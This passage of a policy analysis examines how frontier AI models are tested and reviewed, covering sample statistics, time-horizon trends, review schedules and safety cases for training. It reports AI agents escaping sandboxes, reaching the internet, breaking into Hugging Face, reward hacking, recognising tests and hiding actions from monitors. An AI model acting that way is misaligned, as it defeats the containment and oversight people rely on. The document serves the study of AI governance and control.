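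Stelling and colleagues scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many also wrote that they "may consider" a pause, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have broken a commitment.

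The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The scoring criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a low score partly means that a company organised its framework differently from how he recommends. The vagueness about acceptable risk is harder to excuse, because without a stated limit nobody can check whether a pass mark is set at the right level.

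### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models with a simulated 32-step network attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the model became twice as good.

The observed rate is only an estimate of the true rate, the share of successes that the testers would see if they could repeat the attempt indefinitely. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

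(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap widely, which doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Distributing the nine successes at random among the 20 attempts would produce a split of six to three or wider 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version.

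Small samples are more troublesome when a model never succeeds. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A developer that wants to claim a success rate below 1 per cent needs about 300 straight failures, and each attempt at a long task takes time and money. Even a 1 per cent rate may be too high, because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

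These numbers affect where the burden of proof should lie. The pass mark in the hospital example was one in five, and a model with 3 successes in 10 attempts could have a true rate above or below it. If the developer must act only once the evidence shows a rate above the mark, this model passes. If the developer must instead show that the rate is below the mark, the model fails. A model with no successes in 10 attempts would also fail, because its true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. It would need 14 unsuccessful attempts in a row to pass. A framework that sets a pass mark is incomplete unless it also states the number of attempts and which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

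The intervals also account only for random variation. They are valid only if every attempt is independent and uses the same model, instructions and tools. If the instructions were poor, even 300 attempts could give a precise result that underestimates what the model can do.

### Why a pass proves less than a fail

A model that finishes the 32 steps even once has shown it has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't find a way to get the model to use it. Better software tools, more time per attempt or a little extra training can each turn a failure into a success, and criminals with months to work may find a combination that a test team missed in two weeks. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

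Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails a test if the test finds a dangerous ability. The test finds the ability 70 per cent of the time when the model has it, and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A reviewer who initially thinks the two cases are equally likely should be nearly 99 per cent sure that the model has the ability if it fails, and 23 per cent sure if it passes. Repeating the test won't reduce the 23 per cent if the same weakness in the method affects every attempt.

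A fail also has limits, because it proves only that the model can do the test tasks, which may be easier than causing the harm they stand for. For example, a simulated network may leave out the staff who might notice an intruder on a real network and shut things down. But a false fail usually leads the developer to add some unnecessary safeguards, whereas a false pass can put a dangerous model into use.

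Test suites also run out of hard tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

s = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

In this formula, s is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and the estimated horizon then depends heavily on b. If a model completes 80 per cent of 16-hour tasks, for example, its horizon is 32 hours if b is 2, 64 hours if b is 1, and 256 hours if b is a half.

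METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons have been doubling within months, but new tasks that take an expert a full week are slow to write and time. In June 2026, METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the results: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not regard the figures as robust. If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, the first value would have put the model below it and the other two would have put it above.

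This ceiling stops testers from showing that a model remains below some higher level, which is what a developer of a very capable model most needs to show. The suite can still reveal a danger within its range, since a model that completes every task has plainly failed the checkpoint. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges related limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

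### The case against approving models one at a time

If passes are weak evidence, a regime that treats them as permission may do harm. Westover (2026) argues this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The essay lists only Westover as its author, but Common Dreams (2026) also credits his colleague Nathan Sheffield. It appeared on 30 November, hours before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his proposals for legislation. Common Dreams presented it as a criticism of those proposals, but it applies more broadly to any regime in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy and must halt development if they are unconvinced.

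Westover and Sheffield's main premise is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements that others could always dispute, while companies and investors pressed them to approve the model. They argue that companies would probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This would be worse than having no review, because the approval would reassure people who would otherwise have worried.

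They add that even perfect detection of dangerous deployments would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop. A spy could steal the recipe for a dangerous model that the company never deployed. The ability to stop should also be tested before it is urgently needed. Rivals will find a company's promise to stop later hard to believe, while stopping now requires a sacrifice that shows the company is serious. If only deployment and bad behaviour bring restrictions, companies have less reason to deploy models openly or to run tests in which the models might misbehave.

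Some evidence from 2026 supports them. For more than two years, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short, but it gave up the promise as competition intensified. Its August report contains a long and careful argument, but crucial steps rest on phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the risk those phrases describe is acceptable.

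Other points apply only to a narrow kind of safety case. Stelling and colleagues include protection against theft among the safeguards a framework should specify, so a reviewer can refuse permission to a company with poor security. A safety margin is meant to deal with the cliff, and can do so if it is wide enough. Westover and Sheffield also warn that approval might hold companies back for too long, even though they fear that auditors would approve almost anything. Either could happen, depending on how the rules treat doubt. Weak science leads to long delays if doubt counts against the developer, and to easy approvals if it counts in the developer's favour.

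A failed test is more reliable than a passed one, because a reviewer can stop a model that has already done something alarming without predicting everything else it might do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company ran this case-by-case review itself, under heavy commercial pressure, and the review still stopped a release. This is only one case, and nobody outside can count the dangerous models that passed. But it does suggest that abolishing such reviews would mean losing their more reliable results.

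Westover and Sheffield propose fixed limits on the use of AI for AI research as a stopgap. One option would bar models less than six months old from that work, and another would cap the computing power used for it at zero or at 10 per cent of the level at the end of 2026. Such a rule can be applied without judging a particular model, but someone has to decide when to relax it, and Westover and Sheffield accept that governments should then weigh the risks of particular models. A fixed rule also treats careful and careless developers alike. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they build and how they test them. If he is right, a regime that ignores those differences gives companies little reason to improve.

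Others who share these doubts about testing draw different conclusions. *Certified Uncertain*, which Depp wrote for the advocacy group Committee for Justice, also argues that no finite test can certify a changing system, but concludes that AI needs continuous checking instead of a licensing checkpoint. Continuous checking would catch some problems earlier, but it doesn't address harms that can't be corrected afterwards. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) favours a pace of development that rises and falls with security and society's resilience. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, would probably slow development now, until developers and governments have the security and risk management to slow it more sharply later.

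Fixed limits and case-by-case review can work together, and Amodei's outline includes some of each. According to Common Dreams, officials could block models that failed independent tests, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Westover and Sheffield worry about false assurance, which comes mostly from reading an approval as a statement that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, label the finding with one of four levels of assurance, and withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

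A reviewer could, for instance, let employees use a model with specified tools for two months while monitoring runs. The permission would lapse if the company trained the model further. Permission this narrow rests on a claim small enough to test. After two months, though, someone must be willing to refuse a renewal that the company badly wants. A fixed waiting period has the advantage of applying without anyone having to win that argument.

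## How far apart the checkpoints should be

If a permission lapses after two months, there should be a reason for that interval. A model can become dangerous without anyone noticing if reviews are too far apart, but reviewing too often makes scarce testers rush and spend their time on models that have barely changed.

### Four ways to space reviews

The simplest rule is to hold reviews at fixed intervals, such as every three months. This schedule requires no measurement, and it catches the slow gains that come from better instructions, tools and fine-tuning. But a company may change little in one quarter and finish a much larger model in the next.

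A rule based on training compute tracks training progress more closely. It might require a test each time a model reaches two or four times the compute of the last model tested. Suppose a new model uses four times the compute of its predecessor, with the same methods, and trains at a steady rate for 12 weeks. It passes the predecessor's total after three weeks. Under a doubling rule, tests are due in weeks 6 and 12. Under a fourfold rule, the only test comes in week 12, when training is over. The last doubling always takes half the run, so the longest gap between tests comes when the model is most capable.

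Reviews can also take place at the end of a development stage, such as pretraining or a round of reinforcement learning. Engineers often pause at these points anyway, and a model is easier to test after a stage than during it. The last method is to review a model when its tools or access change. A company that gives a model a web browser, or lets it run the company's servers, can raise the risk without changing the model's weights.

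The EU's rules allow developers to use all four. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to running "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the life of a model with systemic risk. Companies may define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute used to produce answers, or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use.

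A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again when something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. If the company causes this itself, for example by giving the model new tools, it must finish the assessment before it releases the change. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

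The six-month limit applies only to the full report. The code sets no minimum frequency for the lighter tests, although each signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories choose how much risk they will accept, but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. Writing down the trigger points early has the same advantage. A company could still choose points that are far apart, and the AI Office would then have to challenge its justification. Companies can also decline to sign and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

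METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a stricter choice. Its hypothetical developer tests a model at each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) and after each phase of later training. It also tests before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for important internal operations. METR does not recommend the document as a standard, but the list is useful because a change that does not meet one trigger will often meet another.

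The rules also go out of date. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage proposed updating the code every quarter and letting companies follow a version up to one quarter old. He argued that more frequent changes would make it hard for companies to plan.

### The intervals Anthropic tried

Companies have set their own intervals since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the themes that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks share. Anthropic's record is the most instructive because the company later published an account of how its first schedule worked.

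Under its September 2023 policy, which has since lapsed, Anthropic tested a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. It designed the tests to warn early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning, at a sixth of the dangerous level. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to two-thirds of that level. It can then grow by another half before the model becomes dangerous, which gives the testers time to work while training continues.

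After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. The delay was harmless and allowed better testing, but it led the company to extend the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. A more serious problem was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin meant to make the schedule safe. It had no technique for predicting a margin with confidence and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

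The later version required a full assessment when a model was at least four times more capable, measured in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could schedule the next test before the usual fourfold increase. This is a sensible rule for any regime, since a model close to a threshold needs an earlier review than one far below it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) recorded the fourfold and six-month triggers in a comparison of AI companies, several of which had no public safety framework.

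Anthropic replaced the triggers in February 2026. Under the version in force from July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, without tying it to particular releases or to an increase in compute. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

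### From growth to an alarm level

None of these schedules includes a calculation of how much a model's abilities might grow before the next test. A simple formula gives an estimate:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every 120 days, it grows by a factor of about 2.9 in six months. If it doubles every 89 days, the factor is about 4.1.

The formula also gives the level at which a developer should act. Suppose a regulator judges that a model becomes dangerous at level D, and the next test is t days away. The alarm level, A, is the danger level divided by the growth expected before that test:

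A = D / 2^(t/T)

If growth follows the trend, a model below the alarm level (A) today should still be below the danger level (D) at the next test. One draft of METR's example framework included a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, which can serve as an example of D. The table shows the expected growth for three doubling times, with the alarm level for this eight-hour danger level in brackets.

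| Time to the next test | T = 213 days (seven months) | T = 120 days | T = 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 1.1 times (7.3 hours) | 1.2 times (6.7 hours) | 1.3 times (6.3 hours) |
| 90 days | 1.3 times (6.0 hours) | 1.7 times (4.8 hours) | 2.0 times (4.0 hours) |
| Six months | 1.8 times (4.4 hours) | 2.9 times (2.8 hours) | 4.1 times (1.9 hours) |

If the length of tasks a model can handle doubles every 120 days and reviews are six months apart, the developer has to act when the model can handle tasks of only 2.8 hours. With monthly reviews, it could wait until the model can handle tasks of 6.7 hours. A company that dislikes early restrictions therefore has a reason to accept frequent reviews.

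Frequent tests also make the alarm level depend less on the doubling time. With tests every 30 days, the alarm level falls only from 7.3 to 6.3 hours between the slowest and fastest columns, while with tests every six months it falls by more than half. A regulator who doesn't know how fast ability is growing can make up for much of that ignorance by testing more often.

The interval should include the time needed to test the model and respond. If reviews are 90 days apart and each takes 30 days to produce a decision, the model's capabilities can grow for 120 days before a decision. At a doubling time of 120 days, the alarm level is half the danger level, or four hours instead of 4.8. Building new safeguards could take even longer.

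### The dispute over the doubling time

METR's time horizon is the usual source for T. METR gives tasks to skilled people, averages the times of those who succeed, and then gives the same tasks to models, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. In the first results, which covered 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

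In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of that update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the starting date and the choice of tasks.

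The larger disagreement is about whether growth will slow or accelerate. *METR Time Horizons* expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company can quickly expand a small part of its budget, but a large part can't grow much faster than the whole. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, read the February data as a sign that growth is accelerating. METR appears to have published no new horizons since its widely scattered estimates of June 2026, so its data can't yet settle the matter. Until better measurements are available, a regulator should probably use the shorter doubling time, because if it turns out to be wrong, some safeguards will only have been introduced early.

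Even a perfect estimate of T would describe only the frontier, the best result from any company at a given time, and individual models often depart from it. According to akimakimov, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours, although both came out on 5 February 2026. The Opus result was about 2.2 times the previous record, while the trend at T = 120 gives growth of only 1.7 times in 90 days. The horizon of a lagging company's models can grow even faster. If the frontier had continued on that trend, OpenAI would have needed a model with almost four times the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex to catch up 90 days later.

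METR later lowered the Opus figure to about 12 hours. That is a correction by a factor of about 1.2, as much as the formula allows for a month's growth. Two monthly tests can therefore differ because of the method even if the model hasn't changed. Monthly testing is still worthwhile for catching large jumps, but the margin must cover measurement error as well as growth. If a result could be wrong by a factor of two, the alarm level should be half the figure in the table.

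GPT-6 Astra surprised forecasters more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on tasks that a model must complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra completed nearly all of the tasks, but even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above their 2028 prediction.

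The formula's other weakness is that long tasks are not always dangerous. A model that can spend 20 hours tidying a company's software may be useless to someone making a pathogen, while a short piece of advice might be what that person needs. A regulator would need a separate danger level and growth rate for each kind of harm, measured with tests designed for that harm. Nobody has a trend for biology as long as METR's. The calculation is still better than choosing a round number for the interval, provided nobody treats the alarm level as a guarantee.

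### One calendar for every company

So far, each company has been reviewed on its own schedule. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan published online, would put all frontier companies on a single schedule. It is meant to keep most of the benefits of competition while giving researchers time to study each generation of models before companies train the next.

| When | What happens |
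| --- | --- |
| Before training | Companies register plans with the regulator, stating how they expect each model to behave and what would make them halt training |
| 1 January | The regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs, and companies may train the registered models up to the new limit |
| 30 June | The regulator treats all models submitted by this date as if they had arrived together, and takes later ones in order of submission |
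| July to December | The regulator tests the models, perhaps with some secret tests, and outsiders get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour |
| 31 December | Companies may sell the models that behaved as expected and showed no sign of deception, misalignment or other unsafe behaviour |
| The following year | Safety researchers study the approved models and develop new tests |

If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. Companies may train models two or three generations behind the frontier without oversight, and approved models face few restrictions on their use. The plan doesn't settle how quickly the limit should rise, or whether the regulator could change it after giving notice.

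The shared deadline is meant to remove the reward for rushing. A company that finishes in February can't sell its model sooner than one that finishes in June, so it can spend the extra months on safety. Rivals also have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, especially faults they have already fixed in their own.

Companies would comply because they want American customers. The plan's analogy is to drug companies, which often abandon a drug that the FDA won't approve, even if another country would. Light regulation after approval would make the US market more attractive, and the government could use export controls on chips to pressure countries that refused to cooperate. This gives the regulator strong leverage over a company that needs to sell its models, but less over a company or government that wants a model for its own use.

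One objection is that the plan holds back careful companies. A developer with excellent safeguards has to wait until the same date as a careless rival, and a safer replacement for an existing model may have to wait too. The plan also raises the limit for everyone as soon as some models pass. If a careful company's model passes, a rival whose own model failed could therefore start training a larger one, although it would still need approval to sell the larger model.

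Careful companies do benefit, because they lose less by taking their time and can sell a model that passes while a careless competitor waits for another review. The regulator could reduce the remaining unfairness by letting a company release a safer model at any time if it is no more capable than an approved one. The EU code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models is based on a similar idea.

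The objection about uneven progress is harder to answer. The plan assumes that tests developed on one generation will work on the next, which is reasonable when ability grows smoothly. But a new training method could produce a large jump without exceeding the size limit. The author acknowledges that the plan doesn't deal well with improvements after training, dangerous behaviour during training, or risks from models far below the frontier. In the comments, the author told one critic that regulators could probably control compute and run established tests, but might not recognise an important new algorithm. A later commenter worried that a company might find a method 10 to 100 times more efficient and use the resulting model privately without submitting it.

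The exemption for older sizes has a similar weakness. If each new limit is four times the last, a model two generations back uses a sixteenth of the compute allowed at the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, developers working at the exempt size could match today's frontier in about two and a half years, without review. The regulator would have to lower the exempt size as methods improved, or test some of the smaller models.

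A fixed calendar can also take too long to end a delay. The commenter who worried about private use expected the regulator to stop approving models as they approached superintelligence, because every one would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan requires the regulator to keep to its schedule, but it also postpones the next model size when no model passes. Those rules conflict if the tests remain inconclusive for several years.

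The calendar would work better if it set the longest permitted gap between reviews, with earlier reviews when a model gained new tools, improved sharply on a test or exceeded its registered forecast. Companies would lose some of the certainty that makes a shared date attractive, and they would argue about what counts as a sharp improvement. The registered forecasts would help with those arguments, because each company would have written down what it expected before it had a result to defend.

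## Review before and during training

Registering a forecast informs the regulator but does not settle whether the training should go ahead. Some proposals place that decision before training starts, when there is no model to examine, because a model can do harm before its release.

A thief who copies a model's weights during training gets them without the filters that the company meant to add later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can't wait until after training to learn what a model can do, because thieves may already have it by then. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or the higher levels meant to resist hostile states.

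During reinforcement learning, the model also runs code and uses tools, sometimes before it has finished its safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These dangers call for reviews at different times. Security has to be ready before pretraining starts, because pretraining will soon produce something worth stealing. The risk that the model will act on its own grows later, as the model gains skill and tools, so a single review at the start isn't enough.

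### From notice to permission

Belfield describes requirements that increase gradually. At first, a company only has to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As models become more capable, it must also submit a risk assessment, which could take the form of a safety case. The assessment covers the abilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its testing plans. Independent assessors comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves. Eventually, the company may need permission for particular runs, as it would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments.

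A government also needs to detect unreported training runs. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The government could then halt the run, penalise the developer and the data centre, and refuse the company further access to advanced chips.

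The gradual path lets officials practise reviewing risk assessments before they have to reject any. But Belfield sets no date or capability level at which developers would need permission rather than only having to give notice, and a government under commercial pressure could require only notice for years. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction by ending its federal requirement to report large training runs.

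The campaign group ControlAI would start with permission. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated policy brief and not a bill, proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identities |
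| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | A declaration of the purpose and the sector |

The compute licence would cover data centres far smaller than those used for frontier training. About 320 Nvidia A100 chips at full speed perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to reach the training threshold. Ten such data centres together could reach it in under four months, so the low licensing threshold makes it harder to hide a training run by splitting it across sites. It would also burden many operators not involved in frontier training.

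ControlAI's training threshold is the same as the EU's. According to Epoch AI, about 18 models had exceeded it by May 2026. A regulator with enough competent staff could handle that many applications over several years.

The brief's bans are harder to apply because an official deciding on a training licence would have to predict whether a model that doesn't exist yet will break them. ControlAI would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems, even below the compute thresholds. It would also give a board of experts the power to order a shutdown later, and that power depends less on prediction.

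### What the developer has to argue

Most safety cases concern a finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop a system, including its design and training. A safety case for training has to justify an activity whose result is still unknown, so some of its evidence becomes available only after training begins.

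| Part of the case | Evidence before the run | Evidence during the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected abilities | A forecast based on earlier models and planned compute | Tests of snapshots, compared with the forecast |
| Security of the weights | A list of who has access, and the results of practice break-ins | Access records and any attempted thefts |
| Containment | Escape attempts by existing models | Escape attempts by new snapshots |
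| Monitoring | The share of staged misbehaviour that the monitors catch | Real alerts, and how fast staff answered them |
| Conditions for stopping | Written limits, and the names of people who can halt the run | A record of each limit reached and what staff did |

When Anthropic published some early sketches of safety cases, it wrote that a safety case's argument should ideally end in a bound on the probability that training or deploying the system would cause a catastrophe. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

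A much shorter, hypothetical example shows how such a bound can fail. Suppose a company wants to give an existing model eight weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with about a million attempts. The company claims that the model is very unlikely to reach the internet unnoticed. An earlier snapshot tried to leave its sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) about once in every 100,000 attempts. When testers told that snapshot to break out, it failed 300 times in a row, so its success rate is probably no higher than 1 per cent. The monitors caught nine in ten staged escapes.

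At those rates, the model would try to escape ten times during the run. The expected number of escapes would be at most 0.1, and the expected number of unnoticed escapes at most 0.01. A reviewer might find a risk of about 1 per cent acceptable for a model of modest ability.

The least reliable figure is the one try in 100,000, because training can change it. If the model once gets a higher score by leaving the sandbox, it will probably try again. At one try in 1,000, the same calculation gives up to ten escapes, one of them unnoticed. The calculation also assumes that the monitors work equally well against every escape, but a model that gets good enough to escape may also get better at hiding.

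The evidence therefore supports a shorter approval period than the company wants. The reviewer could allow one week, require tests of a new snapshot before each renewal, and stop the run if the monitors record more than five tries in a week. At the original rate there should be about one a week, and chance alone would very rarely produce six.

### OpenAI's rules for its own runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during a pause in its own training. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

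The technical part covers training, containment and monitoring. Much of the training material concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents look for flawed exercises that reward such tricks, and that developers adjust the scoring to penalise the tricks. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of such recognition that block further work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the programs that score the model should not see its written reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to evade monitors that read it.

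To test containment, engineers would first analyse whether the test itself is safe, then use snapshots from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them. This deals with part of the problem in the invented case, because the attacker in the tests improves along with the model in training. Engineers would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the decision. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses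 automatically. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a newly found security flaw might invalidate the safety case.

The dissent report may be the best of these ideas, because the people who write a safety case usually want the run to happen. Giving each leader a veto also lets a single doubter stop the run without persuading the others. But all the leaders work for OpenAI, and at least one probably runs a division that needs the new model. OpenAI would hold the leader in charge of the run accountable for the safety case in performance reviews, which helps only if the company values caution as much as delivery. Auditors would get enough access to check the case but couldn't veto the run.

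The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them and still pretrain a model on a poorly secured cluster. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement on current practice.

### Runs that stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without an order from a regulator. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and studied how the models behaved. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*.

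Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in the meantime OpenAI restricted network access, isolated untrusted code and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Many other tasks stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, and safety research had high priority.

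Despite the new precautions, another escape occurred in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

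During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and concluded that the agents had found no route they could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This search found several ways out in less than two weeks, so a similar search before the run might have found them first.

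Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

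On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its later delay was broader and came at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reported that no particular breach had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic might wait longer if it was unhappy with its progress on safety and security. Amodei considers the six-week delay significant because only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

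These cases show that a company can stop a large run and restart it without losing the project. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop when someone else wanted it to. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to stop, for how long, and what would be enough to resume. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, so one delayed run doesn't mean that Anthropic would support a general pause. A regulator with authority over training could have made OpenAI wait until METR and Redwood had checked the repairs, but nobody had that authority in September.

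### Forecasts, continual training and secrets

The most obvious objection to reviewing a model before training is that nobody can forecast its abilities well. On at least one measure, researchers expected GPT-6 Astra's level of performance to arrive years later than it did. OpenAI itself expects complex new behaviour to emerge at each level of ability.

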